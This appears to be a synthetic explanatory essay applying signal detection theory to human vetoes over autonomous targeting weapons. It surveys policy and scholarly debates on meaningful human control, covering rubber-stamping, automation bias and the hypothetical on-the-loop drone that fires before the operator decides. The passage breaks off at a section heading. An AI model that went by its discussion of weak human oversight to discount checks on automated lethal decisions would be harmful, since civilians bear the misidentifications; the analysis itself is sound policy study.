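# Signal detection and the limits of human control over autonomous targeting

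## The task of the human supervisor, and how signal detection theory describes it

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise. It applies to any observer, human or machine, who must answer yes or no on imperfect evidence, such as a radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft or a radiologist deciding whether a shadow is a tumour. Engineers developed it for radar in the middle of the twentieth century, and psychologists soon adopted it to measure human perception.

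Autonomous targeting is the use of software to find and select things to attack. Its best-known danger is misidentification, in which the software classifies a friendly, civilian or otherwise protected person or object as a valid target. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, note that governments respond to such worries with an assurance that a person will stay involved whenever an advanced system uses lethal force. A human veto is that person's power to stop an engagement that a machine has proposed or begun. How much protection the veto gives depends on how often the person would notice the machine's mistakes. Noticing a mistake among many correct recommendations is a detection problem like the radar operator's.

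### One engagement, step by step

An armed drone might search a stretch of road for enemy armoured vehicles. Its sensors pick up an object against the background (detection). Software compares the object's shape, heat and movement with a stored profile of the target and labels it, often with a confidence score (classification). If the match is close enough, the system proposes the object as a target, perhaps by marking it with a box and a label on an operator's screen (recommendation). The operator approves the attack, stops it, or does nothing, and the weapon then fires or holds fire.

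In military doctrine, this short sequence is part of a much longer one, which *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces through NATO's targeting manuals. For a target known in advance, staff officers compile a file from intelligence, check that the target is a lawful military objective, and rank it against others before passing it to the unit that will strike. That unit must still obtain positive identification, which means confirming by eye, by electronic sensors or by other means that it has found the target the staff approved. For targets that appear unexpectedly, forces follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. They apply the same kinds of test, but with less time for each and often with less knowledge of the target.

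Software can also help to choose targets without being part of a weapon. Sari separates autonomous weapon systems, which apply force themselves, from AI decision-support systems, which produce assessments and recommendations for people to act on. A person who accepts or rejects each entry on a list of suspected enemy buildings has the same basic job as a drone operator judging a box on a screen. In both settings, the job can shrink to confirming the software's output, a danger Sari warns of in automated targeting generally.

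Writers on these weapons call an operator *in the loop* if the weapon needs the operator's approval to fire, and *on the loop* if the operator supervises and the weapon fires unless the operator stops it. Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator, who is on the loop, is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants. An operator in the loop would have prevented those deaths just by hesitating, because the drone could not have fired without approval.

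The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in the United States, uses different terms. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), "in the loop" roughly matches the directive's semi-autonomous weapons. "On the loop" comes closest to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further input but allow an operator to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

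The Department of Defense's category of semi-autonomous weapons corresponds only loosely to "in the loop." A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The category includes some homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch. The operator picks the target, fires, and relies on tactics and procedure to make it likely that nothing else will be in the seeker's view, so the choice is made before the seeker has found anything. A veto can catch a misidentification only if the person decides after the machine has classified the target, and a weapon can be classed as semi-autonomous without meeting that condition.

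The same drone could operate with a person either in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call on each potential target, which puts the operator in the loop. Other weapons have nobody in either position. Russia's V2U, a munition that loiters over an area until it finds something to hit, can reportedly go from search to strike without any operator control, which leaves no human veto to evaluate after launch.

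On-the-loop control is also most attractive when there is the least time to act. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, in attacks too fast or too numerous for the usual procedure. A supervisor may then have only seconds to object.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

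The best-known demand is that humans keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a UK campaign group that works on weapons control. A government minister had just told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports what it finds to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and had judged that such an attack could be entirely legal.

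Article 36 replied that a promise of human control excludes very little by itself, since nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any of the mission's parameters. The group asked instead for meaningful control over *individual attacks*, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested this particular object, and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

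UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that as the phrase spread, people often spoke of "meaningful human control" without adding "over individual attacks", so that it could also mean control over a weapon system as a whole or over some of its functions. The omission matters for misidentification because a commander may control a weapon system well, in the sense of deciding where and when to switch it on, without being in a position to notice that it has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier.

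The United States prefers a different phrase. In November 2012, five months before the British paper, the Department of Defense (2012) issued a directive requiring designers of weapons with autonomous functions to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept those words when it reissued the directive in 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called them central to the American position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

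"Judgment" is broader than "control", because a commander can exercise it hours before an attack, when deciding whether to use the weapon at all. "Appropriate" was deliberately left without a fixed level. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in a 2016 statement that the right amount of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity in the second version.

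The British formula has critics too. In the Modern War Institute essay, Trabucco argues that requiring a positive action before every attack sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes after the attack and so does not change how the weapon behaves during it. Trabucco would also look for human control earlier, in the choices of designers and of the planners who decide where a weapon may operate. Those choices can prevent errors. Confining a weapon to open sea, for example, would prevent most mistaken attacks on buses. But knowing those choices is not enough to estimate how many of the remaining errors an operator would stop.

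Neither phrase is defined numerically, and diplomats and officials still argue over both. An operator can have information, authority and a clearly marked stop button and still let most of the machine's errors through. We can use signal detection theory to calculate how many errors get through.

### Hits, false alarms and two overlapping curves

Start with the machine alone. An air-defence radar is following a large number of tracks, a track being one moving object that the radar follows over time. A few are hostile. The rest are airliners, friendly aircraft and other harmless things. For each track the classifier must give one of two answers, hostile or not, and there are two possible truths, so there are four possible outcomes:

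| | Classifier raises an alarm | Classifier stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Track is hostile | Hit | Miss |
| Track is not hostile | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two percentages summarise the table. The *hit rate* is the share of hostile tracks that set off an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-hostile tracks that do. Subtracting the hit rate from 100% gives the miss rate, and subtracting the false-alarm rate from 100% gives the correct-rejection rate.

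Errors occur because the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the classifier combines a track's speed, height, course and radar echo into a single score, with higher scores for tracks that look more hostile. The scores of hostile tracks form a bell-shaped normal curve around some average, and the scores of non-hostile tracks form another around a lower average. The two curves overlap, so an airliner with a broken transponder in a steep descent may score higher than a bomber that keeps to a civilian air route. Douer and Meyer include the same overlap in their model of a weapon with a human reviewer. In their model, different states of the world produce partly overlapping values of everything a sensor can measure, so a measurement leaves the true state uncertain.

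The observer's *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's spread). If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. If d′ is 1, they overlap heavily, and if d′ is 3, only their tails overlap. Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the hit rate of a medical test.

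The classifier needs a cut-off score above which a track sets off an alarm. This cut-off is the *criterion*, the amount of evidence an observer demands before saying "yes". It can move while sensitivity stays the same. A sentry who expects an attack tonight will challenge more people than the same sentry did last week, and so will stop more intruders but also more comrades, with eyesight no better than before. Trabucco suggests in the Modern War Institute essay that an operator might respond differently to a screen showing a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to one stressing the 5% probability that it is not. If so, the wording moves the operator's criterion, because both screens show the same evidence.

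Nobody can look inside a human observer and see the two bells. But an experimenter can count hits and false alarms, and work back from them to the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half of the curve lies below its average, so z(50%) = 0. About 93.3% of it lies below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so z(93.3%) = 1.5, and by symmetry z(6.7%) = −1.5. An observer with 93.3% hits and 6.7% false alarms therefore has d′ = 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. The formula is exact when both bells are normal and equally wide. Real evidence seldom meets these conditions, and if one bell is wider than the other, the calculated d′ shifts somewhat with the criterion.

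That observer's criterion lies midway between the two averages, which is why the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A graph with the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis shows this trade-off. As the criterion moves from very strict to very lax, the point on the graph moves from the bottom left corner, where the observer never says yes, to the top right, where the observer always does. Its path is called the receiver operating characteristic, or *ROC curve*, a name that comes from radar. When d′ is 0, the path is a straight diagonal, and every gain in hits brings an equal rise in false alarms. As d′ grows, the path bows towards the top left corner, where the observer would detect every signal and raise no false alarms. Two observers at different points on the same curve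 differ only in how cautious they are. To reach a higher curve, an observer needs better evidence or has to make better use of it.

The strictest possible criterion eliminates every false alarm, but also every hit. The Department of Defense expressly rejects that trade-off. In its directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean never engaging targets. Planning for any weapon that fires at all therefore includes some rate of false alarms. The right criterion depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is.

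### How many alarms are true

A hit rate of 93.3% is easily mistaken for a 93.3% chance that any given alarm is right. The chance that an alarm is right depends on something that neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate contains, namely the *base rate*: how common hostile tracks are among all the tracks examined. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three:

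share of alarms that are true = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, 100,000 tracks include 100 hostile ones. The classifier with d′ = 3 and a midway criterion raises an alarm for about 93 of them. It also raises an alarm for 6.7% of the 99,900 harmless tracks, or about 6,670. About 1.4% of the roughly 6,770 alarms are therefore true.

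Nothing has gone wrong with the classifier. An alarm is strong evidence, since a hostile track is about 14 times as likely as a harmless one to cause it (93.3 ÷ 6.7). But the odds began at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 14 leaves them at 14 to 999. A much better classifier, with d′ = 5 and again a midway criterion, would have 99.4% hits and 0.6% false alarms, and about 86% of its alarms would still be false. A stricter criterion does more, at a cost in missed targets, as these four points on the ROC curve for d′ = 3 show:

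| Criterion, in standard deviations above the non-hostile average | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms, if 1 track in 1,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 (midway) | 93.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 69.1% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 3.5 | 30.9% | 0.02% | 57% |

Even at the last setting, which misses more than two-thirds of the hostile tracks, 43% of alarms are false. Changing the proportion of tracks that are hostile has a far larger effect. If half are hostile, as they might be in the middle of a missile barrage, 93.3% of alarms at the midway criterion are correct.

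### The machine's task and the reviewer's task

The human reviewer, who can veto the machine's recommendations, faces a different detection problem from the machine. The machine's signal is a valid target among everything its sensors pick up, while the reviewer's signal is a machine error among the recommendations. The two problems are easy to confuse because the same terms apply to both.

| | The machine | The human reviewer |
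|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | Every object the sensors pick up | Every target the machine recommends |
| Signal | A valid target | A misidentification |
| Hit | Flags a valid target | Stops a wrong engagement |
| Miss | Passes over a valid target | Lets a wrong engagement go ahead |
| False alarm | Flags a protected person or object | Stops a correct engagement |
| Correct rejection | Leaves a protected person or object alone | Lets a correct engagement go ahead |

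The reviewer's task is therefore to detect the machine's false alarms. The reviewer's hit rate is the *catch rate*, the share of the machine's misidentifications that the reviewer stops, and the reviewer's false alarm is a *false veto*. The reviewer never sees the targets that the machine misses, so a veto cannot correct those misses.

The reviewer's signal is a wrong recommendation, and its base rate can fall as the machine's signal, a hostile track, becomes more common. With 1 hostile track in 1,000, 98.6% of the alarms from the classifier with d′ = 3 and a midway criterion are wrong, and the reviewer's difficulty is to find the few real targets. Where 9 tracks in 10 are hostile, only about 1 of the same classifier's recommendations in 127 is wrong. A more sensitive machine, or one with a stricter criterion, also makes fewer of its recommendations wrong, so each error reaches the reviewer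 after a longer run of correct ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when the machine is rarely wrong. If 1 recommendation in 127 is wrong, someone who approves every one is right 99.2% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. A test showing that operators recognise tanks correctly in 95% of photographs does not give their catch rate either, because it measures how well people do the machine's task, on a different set of cases.

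How much the reviewer can achieve depends on their own d′, which measures how well they can tell wrong recommendations from right ones using the available evidence. In Douer and Meyer's model, the human may be unable to observe some of the quantities that the machine measures, and they ask what responsibility a person can bear when all the information arrives through the system. If the screen shows only the word "hostile" for every recommendation, and the reviewer knows nothing else about the case, the reviewer's d′ is 0. Such a reviewer could veto one recommendation in ten at random, but would stop 10% of the correct engagements along with 10% of the errors. To do better, the reviewer needs evidence that differs between the machine's right and wrong answers. This is hard to get when human and machine look at the same blurred image and tend to go wrong on the same cases, a problem called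 correlated errors.

If time runs out before the reviewer decides, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer is on the loop or in it. With a reviewer on the loop, the system engages unless the reviewer objects, so a slow reviewer misses incorrect engagements they might have caught with more time. With a reviewer in the loop, the system fires only after approval, so delay stops correct and incorrect engagements alike.

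## Three views of what a human veto is worth

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about how much protection a human veto gives. Some regard it as a real safeguard because a person knows things the machine does not and can be held responsible for a killing. Others consider it a formality because the person mostly approves whatever the machine proposes. A third group would place the main controls before the engagement, in how engineers test a weapon and in limits on where, when and against which targets commanders may use it.

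All three views mix empirical and moral claims. How often a tired operator notices a machine's mistake is an empirical question that experiments or war records can help settle. Whether a human ought to make the decision to kill, even if a machine would make it more accurately, is a moral question. Some of the best-known arguments for human control are moral and would still apply if operators never caught a mistake.

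### The veto as a real safeguard

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, through the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position. The casualties included two Rangers, one hit by a bullet and the other nearly blinded by a ricochet.

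Ramos thinks AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions between them. But he wants a person, informed by software, to make the decision to kill. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure at an upstairs window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He argues that soldiers use context, behaviour and social cues to work out which, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. In close combat on the ground, he expects people to keep their advantage however much data and computing power engineers add.

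In signal detection terms, Ramos claims that the human reviewer has a useful d′, because context helps to separate the machine's mistakes from its correct answers. If so, even a mediocre reviewer is worth having. One who stops half of the machine's misidentifications halves the number of wrongful attacks, as long as nobody loosens the machine's criterion because there is a reviewer.

His own story only partly supports the claim. All his sources supported the same conclusion, and a second officer reading the same reports would probably have approved the shot too. Context lets a reviewer catch an error only when it contradicts the machine's answer.

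Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, had context of that kind. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down an airliner with 269 people aboard, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He knew the satellite system was new, he thought five missiles were far too few for a real first strike, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flare of rockets. Paul Scharre opens *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, with that night and the tension around it.

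Petrov had a second sensor, an idea of what a real attack would look like, and minutes to think. His case shows that a person with those advantages can correct a machine, but not how often people do so, because nobody would tell the story of an officer who passed on a false alarm that someone else then caught. The low base rate of nuclear attacks also gave Petrov reason to doubt the alarm, whereas the reviewer of a good targeting system has good reason to trust its next recommendation.

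In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) ask what a person must contribute for a decision to count as human. They describe someone in a room who must press a button whenever a light comes on. If each press fires a weapon, the person fires it but has hardly any control over it. A fighter pilot shooting at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to be in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether this particular shot is lawful and appropriate.

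After comparing how people use weapons today, on the ground, in the air and at sea, they settled on three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

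Horowitz and Scharre deliberately omit from their list the power to stop an attack already under way. They point out that nobody has ever been able to recall a thrown rock, and that a definition requiring this power would outlaw most weapons in history and reveal little about autonomy. They defend an informed decision to attack, whether or not anyone can veto the attack afterwards.

One of their reasons is accountability. An autonomous weapon that obeys the law whenever it works properly could still malfunction and strike the wrong people. The operator, the designers and the commander would not have chosen those targets, so perhaps nobody would answer for the deaths. Writers on these weapons call this an accountability gap. Requiring a conscious human decision keeps an identifiable person responsible. This moral and legal argument does not depend on the person being good at spotting errors.

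Other supporters argue from risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges the US Congress to require by law a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions. The paper focuses less on autonomy itself, which some weapons have had for decades, than on the danger of militaries using modern AI in many more settings than those older, narrower systems. On this view, a fixed legal minimum would guard against failures that nobody has yet seen.

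Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critiques of autonomous weapons nearly always compare the machine with an idealised soldier, who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The soldiers who would hold the veto are often exhausted and frightened. Ramos's platoon had been fighting for most of a day and had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet. A fair test of the veto would use people in that condition.

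### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend human control without claiming that humans are more accurate. The two professors of international law accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better. They still oppose using such weapons without human control, because the laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy combatants but never oblige them to.

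Shany and Shereshevsky's main example comes from George Orwell, who, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell saw a "fellow-creature" and did not feel like shooting him. An autonomous weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that widespread use of such weapons would replace selective violence with as much violence as the law allows, all the time. It would also take away the hope, for both the weapons' users and their targets, that a particular death might still be avoided.

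Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in the suffering of war might outweigh the argument, and that a machine that sometimes held its fire for no legal reason would weaken it. They are less concerned about software that only recommends targets, because the operator can still refuse its advice. They consider that formal power sufficient to preserve human choice, even assuming strong automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

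This argument protects people the machine has identified correctly. In signal detection theory, Orwell's mercy would count as a false veto, since he spared a valid target. If Shany and Shereshevsky are right, there is a reason to keep a person in the decision, but their argument gives no reason to expect that person to notice when the machine has mistaken a farmer for a fighter.

In diplomacy, the moral and practical arguments are usually made together. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must keep control over the use of force both to comply with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns. Evidence about catch rates bears on the compliance argument, but the ethical argument would stand even if that one failed.

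### The veto as a rubber stamp

Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), wants people to control weapons too, but thinks a veto often fails to give them control. He wrote the guidelines for diplomats at the UN talks, and chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign for limits on these weapons.

The argument begins with two kinds of reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. Automatic reasoning is fast and effortless, and people use it to ride a bicycle or return a tennis ball. Deliberative reasoning is slow, takes attention and memory, and breaks down easily under stress or time pressure. Automatic reasoning comes first, and a person needs spare time and attention to override it.

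Sharkey lists four habits of automatic reasoning that are dangerous in someone supervising a weapon. People reasoning this way suppress doubt, so they treat an ambiguous object that looks like a target as a target. They invent causes and intentions, and may see men loading rakes onto a truck as men loading rifles. They tend to believe what is suggested to them, including what a computer suggests. They also judge from the evidence in view without asking what is missing, so they may think a man firing a rifle is hostile because they haven't seen the wolf among his goats.

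In signal detection terms, some of these habits shift the reviewer's criterion, so the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting. Others lower sensitivity, because a reviewer who never looks for the reported threat has less evidence to tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would change only the criterion.

Sharkey then grades five arrangements, from a person who deliberates about a target before starting any attack to a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Two of the five are vetoes, and Sharkey calls both unacceptable. In one, a person in the loop must approve the target that a program has selected. In the other, a person on the loop has a limited time to stop the attack.

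Sharkey argues against the approve-only arrangement by citing an experiment by Missy Cummings, an engineer, with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators who only approved the computer's choices became significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. The guidelines object to the timed veto on legal as well as psychological grounds. Under the laws of war, the attacker must establish that a target is legitimate, but a system that fires unless someone objects presumes that it is. According to the guidelines, the demand for fast vetoes also led to Patriot missile batteries shooting down allied aircraft during the Iraq war.

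Sharkey's standard is demanding. A commander should be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to call it off. Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to a 2014 ICRAC statement that set nearly the same conditions. They wrote that people have fired at places they could not fully see since at least the invention of the catapult, so the standard describes a kind of control that has rarely existed in war. The objection is fair on feasibility, but an approve-only operator may still fail to notice errors whether or not a better arrangement is practical.

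Critics call it rubber-stamping when a person approves recommendations without examining them. In *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes (2016) hold that firing on a computer's cue without real awareness of the situation is not human control.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends fully autonomous weapons but is more worried by decision-support software, which leaves the decision on every strike to a human. Because the software gives its recommendation first, it frames everything the person thinks afterwards. People who also believe that the software judges better than they do will tend to defer to it. Wood argues that they then have no control, even though they formally make each decision.

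Shany and Shereshevsky describe how much people defer to machines as an open empirical question, and note that people sometimes show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is correct. Sharkey's psychological argument gives good reason to expect hurried operators to catch few errors, but it doesn't provide a figure that would show whether their veto stops one error in five or none, which is a large difference.

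*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, describes how a weak veto can become normal. Through decades of running highly automated air defences, militaries have come to treat a reduced role for the operator as appropriate. This standard developed through practice rather than negotiation, alongside diplomatic talks on what human control should mean, and the study argues that it undermines those talks.

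### Blame without control

It seems unfair to blame an operator for an error they could not realistically have stopped. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase *moral crumple zone* for this situation. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology and the organisations behind it, by taking the blame for an accident over which they had little control.

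A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research centre in practical ethics, argues that leaving the decision to an armed robot's human controller can make that person formally responsible for something they were not actually responsible for. Institutions may also pressure soldiers to accept being put in that position.

Here accountability becomes an argument against the veto. Horowitz and Scharre feared that nobody would answer for a machine's mistake. A nominal veto ensures that somebody will, but it may be the wrong person. It may also protect the people who could have prevented the mistake, such as the officials who bought the weapon or the engineers who set its criterion, because the person holding the veto is easier to blame.

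The moral charge depends on an empirical premise about what the operator could have done. Ramos radioed his commander at once to say that the decision and the responsibility were his. That was not obviously unfair to him, since he had reports from several of his own people and full authority to hold fire. An operator with eight seconds and the word "hostile" on a screen is in a different position. Douer and Meyer's responsibility model is meant to measure that difference.

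### Control before the engagement

Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot whose experiment Sharkey cites, draws a different lesson from the weakness of human supervisors. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings argues that "meaningful human control" may be a red herring. People asked to watch a weapon until impact are likely to fail. Even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and people in combat must also deal with stress, bias and too much information. Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

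Certification has two layers. First, a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and sets the conditions under which it remains so. Then the weapon's makers and military buyers must prove, by rigorous testing, that it identifies such targets and responds to changing events better than people would in similar circumstances. In 2019 Cummings thought that Tomahawk missiles passed this test against buildings, bridges and other fixed, well-mapped targets. She thought no weapon passed it against moving targets, because the computer vision of the time failed on objects in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. She wanted people to keep identifying moving targets until that changed. She also argued that if a machine ever proved superior, there would be an obligation to use it.

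One of Cummings's examples shows why a late veto can be useless. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a GPS-guided munition, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The weapon hit the coordinates it was given, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong ones, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process had missed the error. The example also counts against relying on earlier control alone, because the people who failed were planners and reviewers working without a pilot's time pressure. Cummings answers that responsibility for such mistakes is at least clear.

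Wood goes further and defends weapons that are *off the loop*, which nobody can guide or override after launch. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible user would therefore keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. The user could also program it to switch itself off after an hour, require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, and give it a list of markings that identify things it must never strike. Wood borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people write them. He argues that people in the policy loop have meaningful control even if nobody is in the firing loop.

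Signal detection theory explains how such limits could prevent errors. Sending the weapon where there are tanks and no bulldozers raises the base rate of valid targets among the objects it detects, so more of its alarms are true. Requiring sensors to agree makes the weapon's criterion stricter, and adding a sensor that responds differently to tanks and bulldozers can raise its d′. These measures work without anyone noticing a mistake in time, but they depend on the planners' assumptions holding until the weapon arrives. If a road crew starts work before then, the weapon may attack the crew's bulldozer, and nobody can intervene.

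Wood replies that the user would still have been in control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters knows that a civilian might be inside, but nobody says the soldier has lost control of the grenade. That is a claim about responsibility, however, and a weapon that is under control in this sense can still misidentify many people. Wood also assumes that the weapon's users know its weaknesses and act in good faith.

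Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the laws of war regulate how people use weapons more than the weapons themselves. Those laws require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to minimise harm to civilians, and to refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. They do not prohibit every attack in which civilians may die. A weapon that would be indiscriminate in a city may therefore be lawful in an empty desert.

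Policy-makers in the United States have favored this general approach. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), an American working paper for the UN talks, states that the Pentagon's directive deliberately permits weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College Press, wants the Pentagon to focus less on what the operator can do once a weapon is active, and to define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement process.

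In a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis argues that the UN talks should focus on the outcome diplomats wanted, fewer attacks on the wrong people, rather than on the process of human control. Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties in recent American operations, recommends a "safety net" of several practices, so that no single person or moment has to catch every error. This is the most openly empirical of the proposals. Lewis would have a reason to keep a last-second veto if it reduced wrongful attacks, but its symbolic value alone would not justify it. Someone who agrees with Shany and Shereshevsky will reply that the outcome includes who makes the decision.

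### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, reject the search for one rule that fits every weapon. They argue that human control must do three things: act as a fail-safe that prevents unlawful attacks, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Whether it works as a fail-safe is an empirical question, while the other two requirements are moral and legal.

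They find planning-stage control, which the Netherlands had advocated, too permissive. It does little for targets that appear unexpectedly, and it leaves a weapon to act alone among civilians after launch. But requiring the same strict control everywhere would rule out missile defences that few people object to. They therefore take Sharkey's five levels, slightly reworded, and let the required level vary with what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works:

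| Arrangement | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Normal requirement |
| Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Normal requirement |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets planned in advance, or for structured settings where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
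| Software attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| Software selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

States would have to agree internationally on each exception. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, would be reasons for stricter control.

The scheme accepts a timed veto for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, where the supervisor has the least time to use it. That makes sense if the main protection against mistakes comes from where the system is used. Most objects flying fast towards a defended base are rockets, so the system will rarely be wrong, whatever the supervisor does. The danger is that it targets a friendly or civilian aircraft in the same airspace. The supervisor would have to notice the mistake within seconds, after a long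 run of correct alarms.

### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is moral, and no measurement will resolve it. Shany and Shereshevsky have a reason to want a person in the decision almost regardless of how many misidentifications that person would catch. Cummings would hand the decision to a machine that had proved better at it. But these writers also disagree about how many misidentifications a veto would prevent, because they answer four empirical questions differently.

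1. Does the reviewer have evidence independent of the machine's? Petrov had ground radar, and Ramos credits soldiers with an understanding of people that software lacks. Without such evidence, correlated errors will leave the second check little to add.

2. Do people still detect errors when errors are rare? The safeguard view needs them to. Certification and tight limits on targets could make the problem harder by making errors rarer still. Sharkey's case is mostly about hurry, but boredom could produce the same rubber stamp.

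3. Does detection survive time pressure and the machine's advice? Horowitz and Scharre think that a trained pilot can make an informed decision in seconds. Sharkey thinks that an operator in a hurry will accept whatever the computer suggests. Both could be right, if the pilot's training and knowledge of the situation supply what the approve-only operator lacks.

4. What has happened in combat? Laboratory volunteers are not under fire, and they do not kill anyone when they make a mistake. Military investigations show how real crews behaved, but they mostly begin after a wrongful attack. To calculate a catch rate, one would also have to count the wrongful attacks that somebody stopped, and those rarely lead to an investigation.

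## How many machine errors a second look can catch

Even a reviewer who is never tired or rushed and always weighs the evidence correctly would let some of the machine's misidentifications through. When these errors are rare, the right policy for such a reviewer can let nearly all of them through.

### When a rational reviewer should veto

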